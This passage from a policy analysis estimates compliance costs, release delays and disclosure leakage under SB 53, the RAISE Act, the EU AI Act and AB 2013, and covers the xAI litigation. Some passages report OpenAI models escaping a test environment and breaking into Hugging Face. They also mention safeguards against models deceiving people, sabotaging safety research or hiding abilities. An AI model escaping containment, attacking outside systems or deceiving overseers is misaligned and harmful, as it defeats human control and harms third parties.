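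The bill also changed after Rinehart estimated its compliance costs. The version he assessed required yearly outside audits and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. The final law has no audit requirement, and according to Morrison Foerster it has no whistleblower protections either. Removing audits and whistleblower protections from the Claude list leaves 1,400 to 1,950 hours in the first year and 540 to 755 afterwards.

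The amendments also added duties, which offset some of that saving. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the original bill required nothing like the transparency report that developers must now publish with each new model. The final law also requires quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, which the Claude list omits. Rinehart's range is probably still the right order of magnitude for New York's law, but it is not reliable for anything more precise.

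His hours also include work that some developers had already done. The Claude list allots 400 to 600 hours to writing a safety protocol, but several of the largest developers already had one. Alex Bores, the Assembly member who wrote the RAISE bill, stressed this overlap, as did the Secure AI Project in a letter to the California Legislature supporting SB 53, but neither estimated its size.

### The cost of an early European draft

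The most detailed estimate comes from The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (December 2023) estimated that complying with the European Parliament's proposed rules for general-purpose models would cost between 0.07 and 1.34 percent of the investment needed to build a model. EU negotiators were still settling the AI Act at the time, and the Parliament's version was the strictest under discussion.

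Unlike Rinehart, The Future Society tried to count only incremental costs, in three parts:

- **Internal evaluation.** Five additional employees, two of them highly paid researchers, would work on each model for three months at San Francisco salaries. Every tenfold increase in training compute would lengthen the work by a third. This came to between €362,500 and €644,042.
- **External evaluation.** Outside experts would charge $3,000 a day, and a model that failed would need a second evaluation. The estimate assumes that 90 percent of models trained with 10^26 FLOP would fail the first time. This came to between €101,162 and €410,201.
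- **Documentation and quality management.** The Future Society took a flat €360,000 from figures in the European Commission's earlier impact assessment.

The total compliance cost is about €820,000 for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and €1.41 million for one trained with 10^26. Investment in the model rises much faster, from about €61 million to €2 billion, so compliance costs are a smaller percentage of investment for larger models.

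The often-quoted upper estimate of 1.34 percent applies only to the 10^24 FLOP model, which is too small to fall under either the American laws or the EU's strictest duties. The estimate is 0.42 percent at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 0.07 percent at the American threshold.

These percentages depend heavily on how one counts the investment. The Future Society counted the full purchase price of the chips and other hardware as a cost of a single model, although a company would normally use the same hardware for several models and for serving customers. If only a tenth of the hardware cost were assigned to the model, compliance at 10^26 FLOP would rise from 0.07 to about 0.6 percent of the investment. The organisation was also advocating for regulation, and in the same memo it recommended stricter binding rules than the negotiators were considering. It described its own calculations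 as back-of-the-envelope.

The final Act and its code of practice differ from the draft, for instance by requiring incident reports, which the draft article did not mention. The code gives no estimate of compliance costs. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that the code's drafters called only for "significant investment of time and resources" in managing systemic risk. It also cites a German government estimate of roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year afterwards. That estimate is for "high-risk" systems, which the Act regulates separately because of how people use them, so it does not apply to frontier models as such.

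### From hours to dollars

Economists who assessed California's privacy rules for the state used a wage of $100.61 an hour for a lawyer. At that wage, Rinehart's upper estimate of 2,810 hours costs about $283,000, or 0.06 percent of revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold.

A frontier developer would surely pay more, since $100.61 is an average wage and leaves out benefits and overheads. Rinehart also quotes a market rate of $395 an hour for contract software engineers. At that rate, the cost is $1.11 million, or 0.22 percent of revenue. If outside lawyers did all the work at $1,000 an hour, it would be $2.81 million, or 0.56 percent. At the lawyers' rate, a company with $20 billion in revenue would pay about 0.01 percent of it.

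### From dollars to lost time

In a race, these sums matter to the extent that they delay a developer. Suppose the computing power used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year, or about 0.44 percent a day. A developer whose budget is 0.44 percent smaller then reaches any given amount of compute about one day later. More generally, if compliance takes a share *s* of the budget and compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the delay in years is ln(1/(1 − *s*)) / ln(*g*).

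| Compliance cost | Share of budget | Setback |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE bill, 2,810 hours at $100.61, budget of $500 million | 0.06% | 3 hours |
| The Future Society's estimate at 10^26 FLOP | 0.07% | 4 hours |
| RAISE bill, 2,810 hours at $395, budget of $500 million | 0.22% | 12 hours |
| The Future Society's estimate at 10^25 FLOP | 0.42% | 23 hours |
| The Future Society's estimate at 10^24 FLOP | 1.34% | 3 days |

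The setback does not grow from year to year if compliance keeps taking the same share of compute. A developer with 99.93 percent of the compute it would otherwise have stays about four hours behind where it would have been.

The calculation assumes that every dollar spent on compliance would otherwise have bought computing power for training, that computing power is proportional to spending, and that progress depends on computing power alone. It also assumes that the foreign rival spends nothing on compliance. Most of these assumptions exaggerate the setback. A company that needed a million dollars for compliance could cut marketing instead of computing power, and it would have done some of the safety work anyway.

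The true setback could be longer if either of two assumptions is wrong. Lost spending takes longer to make up when compute grows more slowly. If compute only doubled every year, the setback would be 9 hours at 0.07 percent and a week at 1.34 percent. The setbacks in the RAISE bill rows are also calculated as if the company spent all its revenue on development. If it spent only half, those setbacks would double, to 6 hours and about a day.

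A more serious objection is that a frontier developer may be shorter of researchers than of money. The Future Society's estimate for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP includes two research scientists for more than five months. If the company has only a hundred people who can do such work, it loses nearly 1 percent of their time that year, compared with 0.07 percent of its money. But these are safety researchers, and moving them to capability research would speed up the next model only if their skills carried over.

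The table excludes delays to a finished model's launch while the developer completes the paperwork. A one-week delay would cost the developer more than any single item in the table.

### Smaller developers

Most compliance costs are fixed. A safety framework, for example, takes about as long to write for a small company as for a large one. The Future Society estimates that compliance costs rise by about 70 percent between the smallest and largest models, while investment rises 33-fold. A compliance cost of $1.11 million is 0.22 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but would be 2.2 percent for one earning $50 million.

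Legislators dealt with this through the revenue and computing thresholds, which spare smaller developers most of the work and exclude ordinary start-ups altogether. In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security likewise described every company it expected its own rule to cover as a "well-resourced" technology company.

Critics have continued to warn about the effects on start-ups, but their warnings often concern an earlier draft. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, told the California Legislature that SB 53 would divert start-ups' resources from innovation. Its letter addressed a version that covered developers based on their spending on compute, not their revenue.

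*New York's RAISE Act* (2026), by the law firm Burgher Gray, argued that the bill's rule on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, would burden well-funded start-ups. The rule would have counted any distilled model that cost more than $5 million in compute as a frontier model. Compliance costs of $1.11 million would have equaled 22 percent of a start-up's $5 million training budget.

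Such a start-up probably would not have had to pay it. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, the heavier duties applied only to developers that had also spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. The March 2026 amendment then replaced that spending test with California's revenue threshold, so the problem does not arise under the final law.

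Companies with revenue just above $500 million are the most exposed, because they bear the whole fixed cost while competing with companies 40 times their size, for which it is negligible. On the figures above, this puts them about 12 hours further behind their larger domestic rivals. Almost none of this delay reduces the national lead, because the largest American developers set that lead and the cost affects them least.

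New York may soon extend the full duties to companies with low revenue. A bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. A company just above that threshold would have spent an average of about $333 million a year, and $1.11 million is 0.33 percent of that.

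### The cost of differing state rules

From January 2027, a large developer will have to comply with laws in California, New York and Illinois at once. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) cites the different deadlines for incident reports as a sign that the requirements vary.

In practice, a company covered by both laws has to meet New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, not California's 15-day one. Both states require the same four facts, so the company can send them the same report. The shorter deadline adds the cost of keeping engineers and lawyers on call to decide, even over a weekend, whether an event qualifies. The Claude analysis estimates that incident reporting under a 72-hour deadline takes 100 to 150 hours to set up and 50 to 80 hours a year to maintain. Even if a company did this separately for all three states, the first year would take at most 450 hours,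 or about $178,000 at $395 an hour.

New York also requires large developers to register with the state by 1 January 2027 and to file a statement every two years listing their offices, contacts and main owners. A developer that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) advises developers to track the duties separately, since they come from different provisions and have different deadlines.

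Large developers must also pay a share of what New York spends running the programme. Their share could cost them as much as the paperwork. California's Department of Justice expected to need about $2 million a year for eight staff to administer SB 53. If New York's office cost the same and eight companies divided the bill equally, each would pay $250,000 a year.

The argument for preemption depends on how these costs add up across states. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Wiley's lawyers call the New York law "another unique state standard" and note the tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal one. The arithmetic supports that wish only if many more states legislate, and do so differently. Suppose that each state's law cost a company with $500 million in revenue the full $1.11 million, with no work in common:

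- Three such laws would cost $3.3 million, or 0.67 percent of revenue, and set the company back by a day and a half.
- Fifty such laws would cost $55 million, or 11 percent, and set it back by almost four weeks.

Four weeks would be a real competitive disadvantage. But the three existing laws require mostly the same work, so even a day and a half is far too high an estimate for them. Fifty entirely separate laws would cost a company with $20 billion in revenue 0.28 percent, or about 15 hours.

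Preemption therefore saves little now and would mainly protect developers from requirements that states might add later. That protection has some value, because New York's new office can add reporting requirements without a new statute, and RAISE Act 2.0 would add quarterly reports on research that AI systems carry out. But a federal law would not remove the European duties. SIIA recognised this in 2024, when it urged the Bureau to align its questions with the EU's code of practice. A single federal standard could also be more expensive than the state laws it replaced, particularly if it required audits, as the FRONTIER Act would.

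### The cost of mandatory audits

Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, and RAISE Act 2.0 would bring them to New York. An audit is the only duty that no company can meet by reorganising existing documents. The company must pay an outside auditor, give the auditor access to its records and staff, and prepare a version of the result for publication.

No market price exists yet for an audit of a developer's compliance with its own safety framework. The Claude analysis estimates that the first audit would take 300 to 400 hours of the company's own time and each later one 200 to 280 hours, excluding the auditor's fee. The Future Society's estimate for external evaluation includes fees, but it covers tests of a single model rather than an inspection of the whole company.

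Four hundred hours of staff time at $395 an hour would cost $158,000, and 100 expert-days of auditing at The Future Society's rate of $3,000 a day would cost $300,000. The total is roughly $458,000, which is 0.09 percent of $500 million, or five hours on the conversion used above. The number of auditing days is a guess, and an auditor who tested models as well as reading documents would need many more.

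The price of an audit could also rise because few people are qualified to do the work. An earlier version of SB 53 included yearly audits but postponed them to give what the California Legislature called the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The Future Society observed in 2023 that academics and nonprofits were doing most external evaluations, so what developers paid then did not reflect commercial rates. If a shortage tripled the daily rate, the audit would cost about $1.06 million, nearly as much as Rinehart's upper estimate for all the other duties combined. That would still set back the smallest company that has to pay it by only half a day, unless the shortage also meant waiting months for an auditor.

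## Whether disclosure duties delay releases or weaken commitments

The setbacks calculated so far exclude any delay between finishing a model and completing its paperwork. A developer that must publish a document by the day of release can write it while still testing the model, so it controls the timing. It would lose that control if it had to wait for an official's approval, because working faster wouldn't shorten the wait. The disclosure laws in force in California and the European Union set deadlines for documents but have no approval step.

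### When the documents are due

Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that SB 53 lets a developer publish its transparency report at the same time as it deploys the model, so the law requires no waiting period between the two. The other documents don't delay a launch either, because developers can publish framework changes and file their reports with the state afterwards.

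A developer whose report isn't ready has to postpone the launch or break the law. SB 53 doesn't require state approval to release a model, so a developer that launched anyway would face a fine. The maximum for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

An alarming report would not stop a release either. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, criticizes SB 53 for not requiring a company to mitigate a catastrophic risk even after finding one in a model already in use.

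SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have restricted releases directly. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and required developers to have a safety protocol before they began training. Tran (2025) reports in *Governing Frontier AI* that two opponents of SB 1047, Dean Ball and the venture capitalist Martin Casado, praised SB 53 as more balanced and realistic.

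The European code is more lenient about timing than SB 53 because a signatory acting in good faith can finish its Model Report up to 15 business days after launch. The code commits signatories to release a model only if its remaining risks are acceptable, but they make that judgement themselves.

In principle, the European Commission could restrict or withdraw a model whose provider refused to document it. No law in force comes closer to blocking a release on disclosure grounds. But this is a remedy for a breach, so it doesn't delay an ordinary launch. The proposed FRONTIER Act would make an annual ownership statement a precondition for development, but a company could complete the statement quickly.

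### What a 15-day delay would cost

If a developer with a four-month lead over a foreign rival launches 15 days late because its report isn't ready, the delay is about an eighth of its lead. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into a single Capabilities Index, on which the best models have recently gained about 15 points a year. At that rate, 15 days of progress is about 0.6 points (15 × 15/365).

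These figures are calculated as if the whole company stopped work for 15 days, which greatly overstates the loss. A later public release doesn't have to slow research inside the company, because employees can use the finished model and continue work on its successor in the meantime. The delays also don't accumulate, as long as research on each model doesn't depend on the release of the one before. If a developer releases six models in a row, each 15 days late, the sixth is still only 15 days late.

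A late release can still slow research indirectly by reducing revenue. Suppose a new model would raise the revenue of a company earning $20 billion a year by 10 percent, or $2 billion. Fifteen days without that increase would cost $82 million, or 0.41 percent of annual revenue. If the company would have spent the lost $82 million on computing power, and computing power for training grows fivefold a year, it falls behind by a little under a day.

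Researchers may also have to stop their own work to finish the report. If 5 percent of the research staff worked only on the report for 15 days, the company would lose the equivalent of about three-quarters of a day of work by the whole research staff. The loss could be larger if the report needed the most senior people, since others may be waiting for their decisions.

Together, the lost revenue and research time amount to a setback of about 1.7 days, or 1.4 percent of a four-month lead. The inputs are guesses, but the setback would have to be nearly nine times larger to reach 15 days.

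The value of user data lost to a delay is harder to estimate. Developers can learn from how people use a new model, and some train on customers' conversations. A company with an older model on the market would still receive data from it, so it would lose only the additional data the new model would have brought in. A later release also delays any rival that plans to train on the new model's outputs, which offsets some of the loss.

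Disclosure duties could also slow research if the paperwork delays a model's use inside the company. SB 53 requires frameworks to cover internal use as well as public release. According to Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, a framework must explain the risk assessments and mitigations in place before a company uses a model extensively internally. If a developer promised to finish a two-week assessment before its researchers could use a new model, the promise could slow research by up to two weeks. However, the developer decides whether to make such a promise, and an assessment it would have done anyway adds no extra delay.

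### Delays that companies have reported

OpenAI has described delays to its research, but it attributed them to security work. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that new safeguards for training and evaluating its models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." The safeguards took substantial engineering work and a meaningful amount of computing power. OpenAI also paused some internal work on a forthcoming model, Astra, until it had stronger controls.

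These delays could reduce a developer's lead because they slowed research itself. But they followed a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The delays are evidence of how much securing dangerous models can slow a developer, and would be a poor estimate of the delay caused by writing reports.

OpenAI described the delays in a post asking California to extend SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the state to require monitoring for serious incidents while models are still in training or testing, along with stronger cybersecurity. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules would slow development and could protect OpenAI from newer competitors. He was warning about the proposed additions, which would regulate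 how companies develop models as well as what they disclose.

European launches provide the clearest cases of AI products arriving late for regulatory reasons. The best-known ones involved privacy or competition law.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Launched in July 2023, almost four months after the US | Privacy: the Irish regulator wanted more information first |
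| Meta AI assistant | Launched in March 2025, nine months after Meta paused its plans | Privacy: the Irish regulator objected to training on users' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months after the US | Competition: Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | Meta announced in July 2024 that it would withhold them | Mainly privacy, though Meta complained about unpredictable regulation generally |

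The AI Act's disclosure duties did not apply to general-purpose models until August 2025, so none of these cases measures their effect. But the two Irish cases show how long a company can wait to launch when it must first satisfy a regulator. They also show that a regional delay can have little effect on research. Google and Meta lost European users for some months, but they could keep developing and selling their models elsewhere.

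No developer appears to have publicly blamed SB 53 for a late release. Companies don't always explain their launch dates, so some short delays may have gone unnoticed. But a company that believed the law was delaying its releases by weeks would have had good reason to say so while lobbying for preemption.

### The incentive to promise less

SB 53 can cause a longer delay by holding a developer to its own commitments. If a developer promises in its framework to have a certain safeguard in place before release, it has to wait until the safeguard is ready or violate the law. It can avoid this by writing a weaker framework.

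The law leaves developers plenty of room to make weak commitments. An early draft required them to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail," according to the California Legislature, but the final text requires them to describe how each developer "approaches" them. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a company could lawfully write that it does essentially nothing about a risk because it considers the risk unimportant.

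A developer that makes specific commitments faces more legal risk than one that makes vague ones. Suppose one company promises three weeks of outside testing before every release and another promises "appropriate" testing. If both test for two weeks, only the first has clearly broken its framework, although the public got the same protection from both.

How strongly this pushes companies towards vagueness depends on what a breach would cost them. If a company saw a 10 percent chance of breaking a promise and was sure the state would then impose the maximum $1 million fine, the expected cost would be $100,000. That is too little to make a large developer rewrite its safety policy. A breach also would not expose the company to customer lawsuits under the Act, which gives private parties no right to sue over noncompliance (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial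 Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

Lawyers may still advise caution. The law firm ZwillGen warns developers that misleading statements in their safety documents can now bring civil liability. SB 53 exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but a company would have to defend its reading of its own document, perhaps in public and with internal emails as evidence.

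Weakening a framework also has drawbacks for the company. It has to publish the change and its reasons, where employees, customers and journalists can read them. Promising less also protects a company less reliably in Europe, because the Commission can find that a provider's risk management falls short of the AI Act even if the provider did everything its framework promised.

This freedom to rewrite commitments limits how much SB 53 can hurt a developer's competitiveness, but also how much it can improve safety. If a commitment threatened to put a developer months behind a Chinese rival, the developer could lawfully remove it and accept the criticism. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a legal minimum for safeguards, which would stop companies from promising less but could also cause delays that they couldn't avoid by rewriting their commitments.

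### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of this part of SB 53 came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating triggered a promise and that OpenAI didn't keep it.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the extra safeguards the framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Those safeguards were meant to guard against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

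OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous, and had explained its reading in the system card released with the model. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts. OpenAI also said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

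Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the framework did not seem ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already led the field in completing tasks independently. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy.

The critics have the better argument about timing, because if OpenAI knew that its framework was ambiguous, it could easily have clarified it before the launch. Whether OpenAI broke the law is harder to judge. A court would have to decide what the original wording required, and whether OpenAI interpreted that wording in the system card or quietly changed it. If the change was material, OpenAI was required to publish a revised framework.

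On the critics' reading, OpenAI should have held the model back until the safeguards were ready, and SB 53 would have delayed the release. OpenAI instead released the model on its own schedule. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action over the release appears to have followed.

### Enforcement since then

California has since sued OpenAI, but apparently not under SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation anyway and served OpenAI with a subpoena. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) adds that his office was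 monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

Bonta filed the suit on 16 November 2026. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition. Neither it nor the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) mentions SB 53. The nuisance and unfair competition claims rest on laws that are much older than SB 53 and apply to businesses generally.

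The suit still bears on published commitments, because Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had been open about its efforts to fix the problem. Whoever wins, a company can evidently be sued over its safety promises without any disclosure statute, so SB 53 adds less legal risk than it first appears to.

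Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation is 400 times as much. His other demands could cost OpenAI far more than the $2,500 penalties. The Associated Press reports that he wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he alleges.

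Promising less would not fully protect a company from a suit like this. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of lacking transparency, and the public nuisance claim concerns how OpenAI tested its models. A company with a vague framework and poor security could face the same claim.

### Whether frameworks have become weaker

The best test of the incentive to promise less would be to compare each developer's framework before and after January 2026 and count how many firm commitments became vague or disappeared. No such study appears to exist. The Future of Life Institute found that leading developers had weakened earlier commitments, but its finding doesn't show how much of this was due to legal risk and how much to competition. A good study would also need a comparison group of developers not covered by SB 53, and few of them publish frameworks detailed enough to use.

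The incentive may change as enforcement develops. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice that California still has to make. If the state insists on specific commitments, companies will have less room to be vague. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 will make breaches easier to find, which gives companies more reason to keep their promises but also to make fewer of them.

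## What rivals can learn from mandated disclosures

If California pushes developers to write more specific documents, their competitors will have more to read. This weakens a developer's competitive position only if it causes leakage, which requires that a rival learn something new because of the mandate and be able to use it to build a better model, or to build one sooner or more cheaply. Information the developer would have published anyway doesn't count, nor does anything the rival could find out by paying for a subscription.

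A rival's gain from a disclosure also depends on how soon the information would have come out anyway. Suppose a disclosure spares a rival two months of experiments, but a research paper would have revealed the same thing three weeks later. The mandate then saves the rival three weeks at most. In general, the rival's gain can't exceed the time the experiments would have taken or the time the secret would otherwise have lasted, whichever is shorter.

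### Which kinds of information would help

The table applies this test to the main kinds of information that the laws cover.

| Information | Who receives it | New to a competent rival? | Useful for building a better model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Public (SB 53) | Partly, since several developers already published theirs | No |
| Evaluation results | Public, in summary (SB 53) | Partly, since a rival can test a released model itself | Slightly |
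| Safeguards | Public, with redactions (SB 53) | Partly | Mainly for making it safer |
| Internal use | California's emergency agency, in confidence | Yes | Slightly, or more if it covers working methods |
| Computing power | EU regulator, on request | Partly, since rivals can estimate it | Somewhat, combined with other technical details |
| Training data | Public, in summary (AB 2013 and the EU AI Act) | Depends on the detail | Yes, if the developer names datasets or explains how it cleans them |

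A foreign rival would learn little from a developer's risk thresholds, because it doesn't need another company's definition of danger to make its own model more capable.

Of everything SB 53 makes public, evaluation results are probably the most useful to a competitor, although the developer chooses how much detail to include. A rival can buy access to a released model and measure how well it writes code, but it can't easily repeat tests that the developer ran before release with the safeguards switched off. Risk assessments often rely on such tests. If a developer reports that a model gives expert-level help with a dangerous task, competitors learn that current methods can produce that ability. This could persuade a rival that an expensive experiment is worth trying, although it would still have to work out how to run it.

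A rival that copied a developer's safeguards would save some safety work, and most supporters of disclosure would welcome that. But disclosing how a developer detects abuse of its service could help people harvest the model's answers without getting caught. SB 53 lets developers redact such details to protect their cybersecurity.

The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the model in the Midas Project's complaint, contains little that a foreign laboratory could build on. It shows that OpenAI rated the model "high" risk for cybersecurity and how OpenAI interpreted a disputed clause in its own framework. A competitor could take the rating as a rough sign of how far the model's hacking ability had advanced. The clause matters to lawyers and watchdogs but would not help anyone train a model. Much of the other information SB 53 requires in such a card, such as the release date, languages and permitted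 uses, is visible to any customer.

The European duties could reveal more, since a foreign laboratory could build a product on the model and then, as a downstream firm, ask for its architecture and number of parameters. These would help the laboratory estimate what the model cost to train and run, and could spare it some experiments with designs of the wrong size. No one has yet tested how much providers can withhold from a customer they suspect is a competitor.

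### OpenAI's training summary for GPT-6 Astra

Developers are most secretive about their training data, but the AI Act requires every provider to publish a summary of it. Blankvoort and colleagues had found no summary from OpenAI by March 2026, but the company has since published one for its flagship model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, a day before the model reached the EU market.

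| What OpenAI disclosed | What a competent laboratory gains from it |
|---|---|
| More than 10 trillion tokens of text, a billion images, and a million hours each of audio and video | Almost nothing, because these are the form's highest ranges and have no upper limit |
| Text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | Nothing |
| Types of website crawled, such as patent repositories and legal resources | Almost nothing without the names |
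| Private datasets from unnamed partners | Nothing it could act on |
| Artificial data generated with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and other models | Confirmation of an approach, without the method |
| Data that experienced professionals created to represent real office work | A hint about where OpenAI spends money |
| Data collected as late as 6 August 2026 | A hint about OpenAI's schedule |

OpenAI's text figure, "more than 10 trillion" tokens, is especially uninformative. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, as Johnston notes in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, so OpenAI's figure doesn't show whether it used more text than Meta did for a model two years older.

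The entry on synthetic data comes closest to being useful to rivals. They learn that OpenAI used its earlier models to generate training data, particularly where other data is scarce. But they don't learn how much data OpenAI generated, how it prompted the models or how it filtered out bad examples, and working that out is the expensive part.

The European form also asks for a summary of the most relevant domain names the company crawled. OpenAI answered with categories of site and named no domains. If the Commission insisted on names, a competitor could search the list for good sources it had missed. How much this document reveals to competitors therefore depends on how strictly the Commission interprets its form, which could change without any change in the law.

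Naming data sources could also help someone sabotage a model. Musser warns in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (2026) that even high-level information about how a developer gathers data can help people plant manipulated material for its models to learn from. This would harm the developer without improving anyone else's model, so it isn't leakage, but it is a reason to be careful about disclosing specific sources.

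### What AB 2013 requires

California's training-data law, AB 2013, has led to the main court test of whether disclosure gives away secrets. Governor Newsom signed it on 28 September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any generative AI system available to Californians and released since the start of 2022, regardless of the developer's size or computing power. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets it used, covering twelve topics.

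Six of the topics could plausibly interest a competitor:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose
- the number of data points, which the developer may give as a range
- the types of data points
- any cleaning, processing or other modification, and the reason for it
- whether the developer used synthetic (artificially generated) data

The other six matter more to copyright owners and consumers: whether the data includes intellectual property, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, whether it contains personal information, whether it contains aggregate consumer information, when the developer collected it, and when the developer first used it.

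The Legislature didn't define how detailed a high-level summary must be. A developer could write "public websites" under sources, or list thousands of them. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) compares a company's choice and treatment of data to a "secret recipe", and reports industry fears that granular disclosure would let competitors reconstruct it. Karthik Kumar, a trade secrets lawyer with no part in the litigation, partly agreed in Finnegan's *What xAI’s Challenge to California’s Generative AI Disclosure Law Means* (2026), saying that details about cleaning and processing in particular could expose a company's strategy. His concern is reasonable, because competitors can collect the same web pages but don't necessarily have the same skill in selecting and cleaning them.

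### xAI's argument

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. It published a short disclosure the next day, which it described as revealing no trade secrets, but argued that the law required much more. It asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. Enforcement, it told the court, would "gut the AI industry", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026).

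xAI relied mainly on the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation. The Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property under this clause since 1984. Developers compete by finding good data that others lack, xAI argued, so information about a dataset is valuable only while competitors don't have it. Publishing it would destroy xAI's right to exclude others and so nullify the secret's value, according to Goodwin (2026).

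PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* describes an example from xAI's complaint. xAI said that if OpenAI discovered xAI was using an important dataset that OpenAI lacked, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it, and that xAI would do the same in reverse. The measures xAI said it uses to keep its data secret include confidentiality agreements, restricted access and alerts when someone moves certain datasets. It also argued that consumers would gain little from disclosure because they can't tell whether a navigation model trained on ten thousand road maps is better than one trained on a thousand.

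The example is plausible, but it supports xAI's claim only under three conditions. The law would have to require xAI to identify the dataset, which is doubtful if it requires only a high-level summary. The rival would have to be able to obtain the data, which may be easy for a public website and impossible for a private archive. And xAI would need to have such a dataset.

Even then, the secret would keep some commercial value. Publication would end its legal protection, but the rival would still have to license the data, clean it and train a model on it. If that took three months, xAI would keep its advantage for those three months.

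### Why Judge Bernal refused the injunction

Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court for central California refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he found xAI could sue because it had published only a limited disclosure and California wouldn't rule out enforcing the law against it. But he also found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win on any of its claims.

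In its trade-secret argument, xAI described the AI industry but said too little about itself. It conceded that many AI companies use overlapping datasets and argued that the differences matter competitively, but it never alleged that its own datasets were unique, significantly larger or smaller than its competitors', or cleaned in a distinctive way. Courts in the region require a company to identify its secrets precisely enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field. Bernal wrote that xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" made it difficult to find in its favour, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

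The judge did accept that datasets could be trade secrets. Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, quote his conclusion that xAI was unlikely to succeed "based on the Complaint as pled", which leaves xAI free to return with better evidence. Courts routinely let companies file such evidence under seal, so xAI could describe its secrets precisely without making them public. Its complaint itself cited orders in cases involving OpenAI and Perplexity that let only lawyers see certain training data.

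xAI came closer on its free-speech claim. It argued that the law unconstitutionally forces it to speak. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, which states can regulate more easily than political speech, and thought it implausible that no consumer could learn anything useful from them. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point. He also rejected for now its claim that the law is too vague, partly because xAI had used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

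### What OpenAI and Anthropic published

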